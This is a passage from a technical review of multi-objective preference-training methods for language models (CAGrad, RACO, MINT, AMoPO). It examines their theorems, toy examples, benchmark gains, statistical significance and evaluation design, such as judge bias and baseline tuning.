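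PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then averages what remains. Like multiple-gradient descent, it can stop at any Pareto-critical point, so the final model may depend heavily on the initial parameters.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed CAGrad to fix this. (They are not the team behind AMoPO.) It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for a direction $d$ that is better for whichever loss would improve least:

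$$\max_{d}\;\min_i\;\langle g_i,d\rangle\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The constant $c$ limits how far the update direction can move from $g_0$. With $c=0$, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows without limit, it becomes multiple-gradient descent. When $c<1$, CAGrad still converges to a stationary point of the average loss. In a test problem with two parameters, gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points. One task's much larger gradient made it bounce between the walls of a steep valley. CAGrad, PCGrad and multiple-gradient descent reached the Pareto set from all five.

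### RACO's correction and its clipping

RACO applies CAGrad to preference losses, with the user's weights in place of the plain average. The CAGrad paper mentions that $g_0$ could be the gradient of another objective but leaves this for future work. Chen and colleagues also add a clipping step, because they found that CAGrad could push the update too far towards the dimension the user cares less about. One training step works as follows:

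1. Draw a batch of pairs. For each dimension $i$, mark that dimension's own winners and compute a DPO-style loss and its gradient $g_i$.
2. Form the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$.
3. Find correction weights $p_i$, positive or zero and summing to one, that minimise $\langle G_p,g_0\rangle+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$.
4. Lower any $p_i$ that is larger than the user's weight $w_i$ to $w_i$.
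5. Mix the gradients with the clipped weights, rescale the mixture to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and move the policy against the result.

The third step is CAGrad's search, rewritten to find one number per dimension instead of one per parameter. With two dimensions, this means solving a quadratic equation. Chen and colleagues set $c$ between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the model.

Because the fifth step rescales the mixture, clipping can change the direction of the correction but not its length. In the two-parameter example, CAGrad puts all its correction weight on brevity. RACO clips that weight from 1 to 0.2, but the mixture still points along the brevity gradient, and rescaling restores its full length, so the update is the same as CAGrad's. With $c=0.4$, it equals 0.8 times the helpfulness gradient plus 0.6 times the brevity gradient. Brevity's share is therefore 43%, although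 the user asked for 20%. Chen and colleagues say that clipping keeps every dimension within its assigned importance, but here it has no effect. In their proof, they list this as a case where the clipped and unclipped directions are the same.

RACO keeps DPO's reference model, but its correction doesn't require one. The correction uses only gradients, and the convergence proof needs smooth, nonnegative losses, so one could substitute SimPO's loss and drop the reference model. Chen and colleagues don't report testing this.

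RACO needs a separate gradient for each dimension, while a plain weighted sum needs only one combined gradient. Each gradient takes up as much memory as a reference model's weights at the same precision. With full training on two dimensions, a straightforward implementation of RACO therefore adds the memory equivalent of a second reference model.

### What the two theorems establish

Chen and colleagues' first theorem concerns convergence. If the losses are smooth, the learning rate is small enough and $c$ is at least 0 and below 1, then any point the parameters settle at is a critical point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w$, and therefore also Pareto-critical. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most

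$$\frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point.

This guarantee doesn't distinguish RACO from simpler methods. It covers $c=0$, where RACO is plain descent on the weighted sum, and the bound is tightest there. At $c=0.8$, the bound is 2.8 times as large. The proof uses only the length of the correction, so the guarantee would also hold for a correction of the same length in a random direction. The theorem shows that the correction won't prevent convergence, but it gives no reason to expect better trade-offs.

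The proof also assumes that each step uses the gradient over the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small batches, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A proof for batches would have to account for noise in the gradients and how strongly clipping responds to it.

Their second theorem shows that, with two dimensions, clipping makes RACO train faster than unclipped CAGrad. Clipping brings the ratio of the correction weights closer to the ratio of the user's weights. This turns the correction towards the weighted gradient and increases the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss per step. The guarantee is strictly better when the two gradients aren't parallel and the correction weights are both above zero and differ from the user's weights.

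But the weighted loss is an odd way to judge a method designed to protect the dimension with less weight. If the correction pointed in exactly the same direction as the weighted gradient, RACO would be plain gradient descent with the learning rate multiplied by $1+c$.

### The toy example

Chen and colleagues illustrate clipping with two prompts, each with one reversed pair, and user weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The starting margins are the uneven ones from earlier, 0 and 2 in favour of the dimension with the larger weight. CAGrad's correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31. Clipping lowers the first to 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged. This raises the cosine between the correction and the weighted gradient from −0.46 to 0.98.

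| | Loss with weight 0.05 | Loss with weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain descent, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Plain descent, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad lowers both losses on the first step. RACO raises the low-weight loss even more than plain descent, because its correction is nearly parallel to the weighted gradient and mostly lengthens the step. Plain descent with twice the learning rate would reach almost the same place (1.53, 0.32 and 0.39).

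After 100 steps the order is different. RACO's weighted loss is lower than CAGrad's but higher than plain descent's, and its low-weight loss is also between theirs. This compromise is temporary, because by the first theorem all three methods are converging to the single minimum of this example's weighted loss, where the individual losses are 3.00 and 0.05. Plain descent is already close to that minimum, and the other two are further away.

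On a single reversed pair, CAGrad and RACO both move towards $z=\log(w_1/w_2)$ more slowly than plain descent. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so CAGrad puts all its correction weight on the dimension that is getting worse. The correction then points directly opposite the weighted gradient, and clipping does not change it. The resulting step is $1-c$ times the plain one, so with $c=0.4$ both methods move at 60% of plain descent's speed.

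The three results after 100 steps also lie on the same Pareto front, to within rounding, so none beats another on both dimensions. A developer could reach RACO's result by running plain descent to convergence with weights of about 0.11 and 0.89, and CAGrad's with about 0.17 and 0.83. In this example, correcting the gradient has the same effect as choosing different weights or stopping earlier.

The example has only two free parameters, one for each margin. In a language model, the margins share parameters, so a correction could yield improvements that plain descent misses. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than with DPO loss weighting in their experiments with real models.

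### Fixed weights against gradient methods

Xin and colleagues have already run the more general comparison in multi-task learning. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese with five specialised methods, including PCGrad, multiple-gradient descent and random loss weighting. They compared these with fixed weights that ranged from 10% to 90% French. Every specialised method ended on the curve that the fixed weights traced. In most runs of the methods that adjust weights, the weights barely changed.

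The results were even less favourable when Romanian, which had far less training data, replaced Chinese. A fixed split of about 30/70 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues think that poor tuning explains some of the gains in earlier papers. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. A small shift in such a grid changed the best result six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings with a new random seed. A method can therefore appear to win just because its grid included a better rate, and repeating the runs with new seeds won't reveal this.

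Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that time to train a model four times as deep with fixed weights instead improved the whole trade-off curve.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler weighting. They added up the task losses unweighted and used standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout. No specialised method consistently did better in either supervised or reinforcement learning. They suggest that specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

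Hu and colleagues wrote their theoretical analysis partly as a reply to such results. They prove that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions, and they report an experiment on real data in which specialised methods found balanced solutions that weighted sums didn't. But their proofs cover networks too small for the tasks they are trained on, and it isn't clear how closely a language model with billions of parameters resembles such a network.

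Correction can also help only if the gradients conflict. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured gradients while pretraining language models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters. The cosine similarity seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and was mostly positive between kinds of English text. PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary data mixing because it had almost nothing to correct. Conflict is more common elsewhere. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a negative ratio of 53.8% between the gradients for writing a report and those for meeting clinical constraints.

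None of these studies trained on preference pairs, where conflict should be sharper. In translation, the input indicates which language to write, but a reversed pair attaches opposite labels to the same input. But more conflict doesn't necessarily make correction more useful, because much of it comes from reversed pairs, and no update can improve both dimensions on a single reversed pair. A convincing test of RACO would compare it with a fine sweep of fixed weights, with the learning rate tuned for each.

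### MINT: choosing pairs by their weakest dimension

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) resolves the disagreement before training starts. It gives each pair a single preference label, based on the dimension where an answer is weakest, and leaves DPO's loss unchanged.

The MINT experiments used two dimensions, progress on the task and emotional quality, in emotional-support conversations and price negotiations. For each turn, the starting model writes eight candidate replies. It gets different instructions, such as to focus on the task or on rapport, to make the candidates more varied, and the training prompts omit these instructions. A judge model scores every candidate from 0 to 1 on each dimension. MINT ranks the candidates by the lower of their two scores, breaking ties by the sum, and takes the top candidate as the winner and the bottom one as the loser. It discards turns where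 the winner's and loser's lower scores differ by less than 0.25.

Taking the minimum is the extreme case of a family of averages. For scores $a$ and $b$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p(a,b)=\Big(\frac{a^p+b^p}{2}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, the lower score counts for more. Here are models A, B and D from earlier, treated as candidate answers with their scores divided by ten:

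| Rule | A (0.9, 0.2) | B (0.5, 0.5) | D (0.4, 0.4) | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p=1$) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A | D |
| Geometric mean ($p\to0$) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B | D |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B | A |
| Minimum ($p\to-\infty$) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B | A |

Ranking candidates by their minimum score selects the even compromise, which no weighted sum could select. It also makes A the loser, although A is on the Pareto front and D isn't. The loser isn't always the most lopsided candidate, although Tu and colleagues describe it that way. An answer that scored 0.1 on both dimensions would be perfectly balanced and would still lose to all three.

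Having eight candidates matters as much as the rule, because the model may write one that is both complete and brief, which MINT can then select. No rule could select such an answer from only a long one and a short one.

MINT needs no preference weights, as Tu and colleagues state, so a user can't ask for an 80/20 split. They also state that it needs no auxiliary models, but it depends on a judge model, Llama 3.1 8B in their experiments, for 16 scores per turn. The judge runs before training, so MINT is reward-free in the sense used here, though it needs more scoring than a dataset of ready-made pairs would. MINT also keeps DPO's reference model, but this takes little extra memory in their set-up because they trained a small adapter on top of a frozen model, and switching the adapter off gives back the reference model.

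On held-out emotional-support conversations, MINT raised the average of the lower score from 0.37 to 0.64, according to the same judge that had selected the pairs.

Ranking by minimum makes sense only if the same score means the same thing on both dimensions. Adding a constant to every score on one dimension doesn't affect a ranking by weighted sum, but it can change a ranking by minimum. If a more generous judge gave every answer in the table 0.3 more for brevity, A and B would tie with a minimum of 0.5, A would win the tie on its higher total, and D would become the loser. If the judge always scored brevity below helpfulness, MINT would select on brevity alone, except when breaking ties.

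## How much better did AMoPO score than other methods?

The case for AMoPO depends on its models' scores, because it neither corrects conflicting gradients nor selects pairs by their weakest dimension. Liu and colleagues report that AMoPO beat seven other methods by 28.5% on average, but most of that figure comes from a single method with very low scores. Compared with the best of the other methods, AMoPO's lead is small on the 7-billion-parameter model and clearer on the 14-billion-parameter one.

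### The experiment

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, two chat models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, on the HelpSteer2 dataset. They compared AMoPO with seven other methods. DPO, SimPO, ORPO and Cal-DPO learn from one preference label per pair. Cal-DPO is a variant of DPO that also pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed target values. MODPO, SPO and controllable preference optimisation handle several dimensions.

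GPT-4o judged all three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, it chose between the trained model's answer and one from an older GPT-4 model, so a score of 50% means the two did equally well. On MT-Bench, it rated answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The raw win rates here can't be compared with the scores from Meng and colleagues, who used GPT-4 Turbo as their AlpacaEval 2 judge and mostly quoted length-controlled scores.

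| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 14B (%) | Arena-Hard, 7B (%) | Arena-Hard, 14B (%) | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45.2 | – | 52.2 | – | 8.40 | – |
| AMoPO | 58.5 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 73.4 | 8.63 | 9.0 |
| SimPO | 56.1 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 8.50 | 8.90 |
| MODPO | 52.8 | 55.7 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 8.57 | 8.72 |
| Controllable preference optimisation | 52.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 8.43 | 8.8 |
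| Cal-DPO | 41.7 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 65.8 | 8.60 | 8.68 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 66.8 | 8.58 | 8.77 |
| SPO | 41.2 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 8.58 | 8.8 |
| ORPO | 13.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 7.92 | 8.07 |

AMoPO scores highest in every column. It leads the runner-up by 2.4 points at 7B and 4.9 at 14B on AlpacaEval 2, and by 0.2 and 2.2 on Arena-Hard.

Each benchmark gives one overall verdict per answer, so these scores measure general quality rather than balance between dimensions. They also don't correct for length, although judge models tend to favour longer answers. Liu and colleagues give the average length of AMoPO's answers but not of its rivals'. In a separate test, however, GPT-4o rated AMoPO's answers as less wordy than those of the three multi-dimensional methods.

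### Where the 28.5% comes from

For each rival and model size, Liu and colleagues worked out AMoPO's percentage gain on each benchmark and averaged the three. This produced 14 figures:

| Rival | AMoPO's average gain at 7B | AMoPO's average gain at 14B |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 163.5% | 122.0% |
| Cal-DPO | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| DPO | 18.6% | 8.6% |
| SPO | 16.4% | 6.6% |
| Controllable preference optimisation | 6.3% | 5.4% |
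| MODPO | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| SimPO | 2.1% | 6.1% |

The mean of the 14 figures is 28.5%, but it falls to 9.5% without ORPO, and the median of all 14 is 8.4%. ORPO raises the mean so much because a percentage gain grows without limit as the other method's score approaches zero. On AlpacaEval 2 at 7B, for example, AMoPO scored 58.5 and ORPO scored 13.1, which is a gain of 347%.

MT-Bench distorts the average in the other direction because its ratings stop at 10. If one method scored 8.5, no other method could beat it by more than 18%.

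By Liu and colleagues' own measure, AMoPO gains 2.1% over the best alternative at 7B, SimPO, and 5.4% over the best at 14B, controllable preference optimisation. SimPO is the more informative comparison at both sizes, because AMoPO is essentially SimPO with added prompts and weights. At 7B, SimPO improved on the untrained starting point by 10.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.0 on Arena-Hard, while AMoPO improved on that starting point by 13.3 and 12.2, so SimPO provides most of the gain at that size.

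### How much of the lead could be chance?

A benchmark uses a limited number of prompts, and a different set would give a slightly different win rate. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the AMoPO 7B model's score is 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and 2.1 points on Arena-Hard (500 prompts). The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is larger, about 2.5 and 3.0 points if their results are independent. The true values are probably somewhat lower, because all the models answered the same prompts and tend to do badly on the same ones.

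At 7B, AMoPO's 2.4-point lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 is about one standard error. Its 0.2-point lead on Arena-Hard amounts to one prompt out of 500. On MT-Bench, it leads Cal-DPO by 0.03, or a total of 2.4 rating points over 80 questions.

The 14B results are stronger. AMoPO leads SimPO by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.6 on Arena-Hard, and each lead is about two standard errors. Since the two benchmarks use different prompts, luck with the prompts is unlikely to explain both leads.

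These estimates cover only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Training the same method twice with different random seeds also gives different scores, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. AMoPO also draws its weights at random, which adds more variation. Three or more runs each of AMoPO and SimPO would show whether the 14B lead is larger than the variation between runs.

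### Were the rivals well tuned?

Before any preference training, the 7B model scored 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO, Cal-DPO, SPO and ORPO all lowered that score. Liu and colleagues don't report the 14B model's score before preference training.

DPO, Cal-DPO and SPO each lost about four points on AlpacaEval 2 but raised the Arena-Hard score, so their training wasn't a complete failure. ORPO did much worse, losing 32 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 25 on Arena-Hard. When Meng and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model, DPO and ORPO both raised its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.7% to 24.9%.

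The training data may partly explain ORPO's score of 13.1%. Meng and colleagues built their pairs from answers that the Mistral model wrote itself. HelpSteer2 came out before Qwen2.5, so its answers came from other sources, and some may be worse than what Qwen2.5 would write. If so, ORPO's supervised term would make the policy worse by training it to imitate the winning answers. But controllable preference optimisation also begins by fine-tuning on the dataset's answers, and it scored 52.0%, so the data alone probably don't account for ORPO's score.

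The settings are also a reason for doubt. Liu and colleagues used learning rates between 0.0000003 and 0.000005 for the compared methods, a 17-fold range, without giving the rate they chose for each. Several of the other settings lie outside the ranges that earlier work found useful:

| Method | Setting used for the comparison with AMoPO | Earlier advice or results |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta=0.2$ | Meng and colleagues tried 0.01 to 0.1; Gorbatovski and colleagues did best with 0.003 on an 8B model |
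| SimPO | $\beta=0.8$, $\gamma=2.0$ | Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5 |

A high $\beta$ keeps DPO's policy close to the starting model. That could explain why DPO improved so little on Arena-Hard, but not why its AlpacaEval 2 score fell.

With these settings, SimPO reaches its target only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is at least 2.5 higher than the rejected response's. The recommended ranges require a lead of at most 0.75. Meng and colleagues found that too high a target lowered the win rate, so a better-tuned SimPO might have closed the small gap at 7B.

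How unfair this was to SimPO depends on whether AMoPO's loss also included the target of 2.0, which appears in its table of settings but not in its formula. If it did, both methods used the same unusual target, so the comparison is a reasonable test of the added prompts and weights. Otherwise, part of AMoPO's lead could come from leaving out a target that was too high.

### Adding a reference model, removing length normalisation

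Liu and colleagues also trained two altered versions of AMoPO, one with a reference model and one without length normalisation.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, 7B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 14B (%) | Arena-Hard, 7B (%) | Arena-Hard, 14B (%) | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMoPO | 58.5 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 73.4 | 8.63 | 9.0 |
| With a reference model | 43.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 8.55 | 8.74 |
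| Without length normalisation | 40.5 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 72.0 | 8.27 | 8.7 |

Both changes lowered every score. On AlpacaEval 2 at 7B, both versions did worse than the model before preference training.

The result for length normalisation agrees with Meng and colleagues' tests of SimPO, though the size of the fall may depend on $\beta$. In the earlier example, the 200-token winner's summed log-probability was 70 lower than the 100-token loser's, so with $\beta=0.8$ the margin is −56 and the pair gets a gradient factor of about 1. If the shorter answer were the winner, the margin would be +56 and the policy would learn almost nothing from the pair. Training would mostly push the policy towards longer answers. A much smaller $\beta$ would reduce this effect, but Liu and colleagues don't report tuning the altered versions separately.

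The reference-model result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model can add complexity and alignment problems, but the 15-point drop at 7B is much larger than the gap of about four points between length-normalised DPO and SimPO in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

It is also unclear how the reference model entered the loss. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the winner and both answers have 200 tokens. If the loss averages the log-ratios over tokens, then with $\beta=0.8$ it falls until the winner has gained 250 in log-probability relative to the loser, and then rises. If it sums them, it starts to rise after a gain of only 1.25. The same $\beta$ therefore allows either a lot of drift from the reference model or almost none, and either could be a poor choice. The experiment shows that adding a reference model to AMoPO without retuning makes it worse, but not that AMoPO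 would beat a tuned version with a reference model.

A more useful test would have removed the prompts that name a dimension and a score, since these are AMoPO's main addition to SimPO. Fixed equal weights gave nearly the same results as the adaptive ones at 7B and 14B, so any real gain more likely came from the prompts. Giving the untrained model whatever prompt AMoPO's model received in testing would also show how much the prompt contributes by itself.

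### GPT-4o as scorer and judge

GPT-4o both scored the training answers for instruction following and judged the benchmarks. AMoPO puts those scores into its prompts, while DPO and SimPO never use them, so AMoPO's answers could be closer to what GPT-4o in particular rates highly. The effect is probably limited if the scores changed only the prompts and not which answer was treated as better, as AMoPO's printed loss implies.

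The judging prompt also names the three dimensions that AMoPO trains on. In the second of its two worked examples, an answer is preferred for being "more helpful, correct and instruction-following". The MT-Bench prompt includes correctness and helpfulness as criteria. These are sensible criteria for any answer, but naming them rewards those dimensions more directly than a neutral prompt would.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o score AlpacaEval 2 answers on each dimension. At 14B, AMoPO scored highest on all three, while SimPO lagged on helpfulness and MODPO on instruction following. This is some evidence that AMoPO improves the dimensions evenly, but it was trained on GPT-4o's scores for the same dimensions, produced with the same instructions.

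In a further test, GPT-4o compared AMoPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers directly with those of six rivals. AMoPO won 81.5% of the comparisons on average, which is far more than its benchmark scores would suggest. The Bradley-Terry model can turn two models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo into a prediction of how they would do against each other:

| Rival | Predicted win rate for AMoPO | Reported win rate for AMoPO |
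|---|---|---|
| ORPO, 7B | 90% | 89.2% |
| DPO, 7B | 67% | 82.0% |
| SimPO, 7B | 52% | 76.1% |
| ORPO, 14B | 88% | 90.0% |
| SimPO, 14B | 56% | 81.2% |
| Controllable preference optimisation, 14B | 55% | 78.1% |

The predictions are calculated from the benchmark scores, assuming that each model has one overall strength. They fit ORPO well but are about 25 points too low for SimPO.

One possible reason is that models trained from the same starting point often write similar answers, so a judge's slight preference decides many comparisons. When Liu and colleagues asked for an ice-cream shop's motto, the model trained with controllable preference optimisation wrote "Indulge in History, One Scoop at a Time". AMoPO's motto was the same except for an added "Savor the Moment", and in the printed verdict the judge preferred it for that phrase.

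The small preference could come from something AMoPO does better or from the position of its answers in the judging prompt, since judge models often favour whichever answer comes first or second. Liu and colleagues don't report swapping the order. Running each comparison in both orders would distinguish the two explanations.

### Human ratings and TruthfulQA

Two smaller tests don't depend on GPT-4o's ratings. In the first, five people rated three of the 14B models' answers to 60 prompts, 20 from each benchmark, using the same 0-to-4 criteria as GPT-4o. The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

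| Dimension | AMoPO | MODPO | Controllable preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.49 ± 0.06 | 3.41 ± 0.08 | 3.25 ± 0.16 |
| Correctness | 3.22 ± 0.02 | 3.20 ± 0.07 | 2.95 ± 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 3.19 ± 0.04 | 3.12 ± 0.07 | 2.90 ± 0.16 |

AMoPO came first on all three dimensions, but its lead over MODPO was only 0.02 to 0.08. The standard deviations are so small that they probably describe differences between the raters' averages rather than between answers. If scores for individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is plausible on this scale, the mean over 60 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.10, and the lead over MODPO could easily be due to chance. AMoPO's lead of 0.24 to 0.29 over controllable preference optimisation is more convincing.

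The raters also disagreed with GPT-4o about the two rival methods. They put MODPO clearly ahead of controllable preference optimisation, but GPT-4o had put MODPO behind on all three benchmarks at 14B. A three-point gap on AlpacaEval 2, like the one between these methods, may therefore not reflect what people prefer. The raters did not assess SimPO, the method AMoPO extends, so there is no human evidence on whether AMoPO improves on it.

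The second test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC2 score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers in a list of true and false ones, so it needs no judge. AMoPO's 14B model scored 0.810, compared with 0.791 for controllable preference optimisation and 0.790 for MODPO. Liu and colleagues call this a 1.8% improvement, though the differences are 1.9 and 2.0 percentage points. They don't report a score for the model before preference training, so AMoPO may have made it more truthful or only reduced its truthfulness less than the other two methods did.

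## Do the trained models balance dimensions that conflict?

AMoPO's benchmark scores measure overall quality, but a test of balance needs dimensions that favour different answers. The three dimensions Liu and colleagues trained on mostly favour the same answers. Their later test with harmlessness and verbosity is therefore more relevant, as are the RACO experiments, which used AMoPO as a baseline on data with many reversed pairs.

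### How much do AMoPO's own dimensions conflict?

The correlation between two dimensions roughly determines how many pairs of answers they rank in opposite orders. If the differences between the two answers' scores on each dimension follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

| Correlation | Share of reversed pairs |
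|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.31 | 60% |

The last row matches the Reddit summaries that Chen and colleagues used to train RACO. With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that learned only to prefer the more helpful answer would also prefer the more correct one 86% of the time. Both scores would rise in training, but that wouldn't show that the policy had learned to balance helpfulness and correctness.

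The scoring instructions in Liu and colleagues' appendix make a high correlation likely. An answer gets the top mark for correctness only if it includes every necessary detail, which is also a large part of being helpful. The instructions for all the dimensions also open with the same request, to evaluate how well the output matches the intent of the task.

This similarity is another reason to expect the three margins to rise together during training, as they did. When Liu and colleagues fitted a line to each pair of margins, the slope was steepest between helpfulness and correctness. They suggest that a developer who finds it hard to raise correctness directly could start with helpfulness. But any two quantities that rise over the same training steps will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. A proper test would be to train on the helpfulness term alone and then measure correctness.

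### AMoPO's test with harmlessness and verbosity

Liu and colleagues then looked at harmlessness and verbosity, two dimensions that might conflict with helpfulness. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, GPT-4o scored answers from AMoPO and three other multi-dimensional methods. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 4, and harmlessness is the share of answers judged safe. Verbosity runs from 0 (most succinct) to 4 (wordiest), and lower is better.

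| Method | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 7B | Verbosity, 7B | Helpfulness, 14B | Harmlessness, 14B | Verbosity, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMoPO | 2.97 | 79% | 2.75 | 3.59 | 85% | 2.68 |
| MODPO | 2.88 | 75% | 2.86 | 3.53 | 84% | 2.81 |
| Controllable preference optimisation | 2.83 | 77% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 72% | 3.05 |
| SPO | 2.82 | 71% | 2.90 | 3.15 | 78% | 2.89 |

AMoPO has the best score in every column, but some of its leads are small. At 14B, its one-point lead over MODPO on harmlessness is about eight answers out of 805, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. At 7B, its two-point lead over controllable preference optimisation is about one standard error.

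The other leads are a little more reliable. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 0.04. AMoPO's helpfulness leads over MODPO are then about 2.3 standard errors at 7B and 1.5 at 14B. Its verbosity leads are about three standard errors at both sizes, so it probably wrote less wordy answers than the other three methods.

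None of this shows much about trade-offs. Liu and colleagues describe no training on harmlessness or verbosity, so the models probably came from the earlier experiment. They report one model per method and size, and did not vary the weights on the dimensions to see how improving one affects another. They also give no scores for the starting models, so it is unclear whether AMoPO made them safer or less safe.

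In the harmlessness evaluation, GPT-4o marked between 15% and 29% of the answers as unsafe, which is odd because AlpacaEval 2 consists mostly of everyday requests. Its instructions list hate speech, violence, profanity and other harmful content, but they begin with the same request to check the answer against the intent of the task. GPT-4o may therefore have failed some answers because they did not fit that intent. If so, the harmlessness score partly measured helpfulness, and the two would be less likely to conflict.

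### How to read a Pareto front

A stronger test is to train one model at each of several weight settings and score every model on both dimensions. Plotting these scores, with one dimension on each axis, gives a front for each method. Models further up and to the right are better.

Suppose method P produces three models, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (2, 9), (5, 6) and (9, 2), and method Q produces three with scores of (3, 9), (6, 7) and (9, 3). Each model from Q dominates the corresponding model from P, so Q's front lies outside P's. If Q's middle model scored (7, 4) instead, neither middle model would dominate the other. Q's middle model might only be further along the same curve towards helpfulness, at a point P could also reach with different weights.

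Comparing methods at equal weights can mislead, because a weight of 0.8 in one method may have about the same effect as 0.6 in another. Only the whole front shows whether either method does better on both dimensions. The lines between points are guesses, though, because nobody has trained the models they represent.

Such plots often include the starting model. A trained model above and to the right of it has improved on both dimensions, while one above and to the left has improved on the vertical dimension but worsened on the horizontal one.

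### RACO's experiments on summaries

Chen and colleagues compared RACO, which corrects conflicting gradients, with AMoPO and DPO loss weighting. They tested five weights on one dimension (0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8) and put the remaining weight on the other.

The team first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using the mostly reversed pairs described earlier. Human raters had marked the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one automatically counted as more concise. The team checked each model every 100 training steps on 2,000 held-out pairs.

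On Qwen3-4B with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, AMoPO and DPO loss weighting generally improved the favoured dimension but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. On the Llama model with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO improved conciseness. RACO's Pareto front lay outside those of the other two methods on both models.

These results don't come from summaries that the models wrote. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each policy preferred the winning summary in pairs that already existed. For quality, with $\ell_\theta(y)$ again standing for the log-probability of a whole answer, the measure is

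$$m_{\text{qual}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

and the one for conciseness, $m_{\text{conc}}$, is the same with that dimension's winners and losers.

On a reversed pair, the two measures always add up to exactly one, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. No policy can raise both. Write $A$ for the average on the pairs where the two dimensions agree. If 60% of the held-out pairs are reversed, as in the full dataset, then

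$$m_{\text{qual}}+m_{\text{conc}}=0.6+0.8A$$

Both measures can rise together only if $A$ rises, that is, if the policy gets better at ranking pairs whose better summary is also the shorter one. RACO's joint improvement must therefore come at least partly from the 40% of pairs without a conflict. Improving on those pairs is still useful, since a method that neglects them misses an easy gain, but it doesn't resolve the conflict in the other 60%.

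The measure is also a poor fit for AMoPO, because it adds up log-probabilities while AMoPO's loss averages them. Suppose a 40-token summary wins on quality with an average of −1.0 per token, and a 20-token summary loses with −1.5. Under AMoPO's loss, the policy already prefers the better summary by 0.5 per token. But the totals are −40 and −30, so this pair adds almost nothing to $m_{\text{qual}}$ and nearly the maximum to $m_{\text{conc}}$. DPO's loss uses totals, though it doesn't match the measure exactly because it compares the policy with a reference model.

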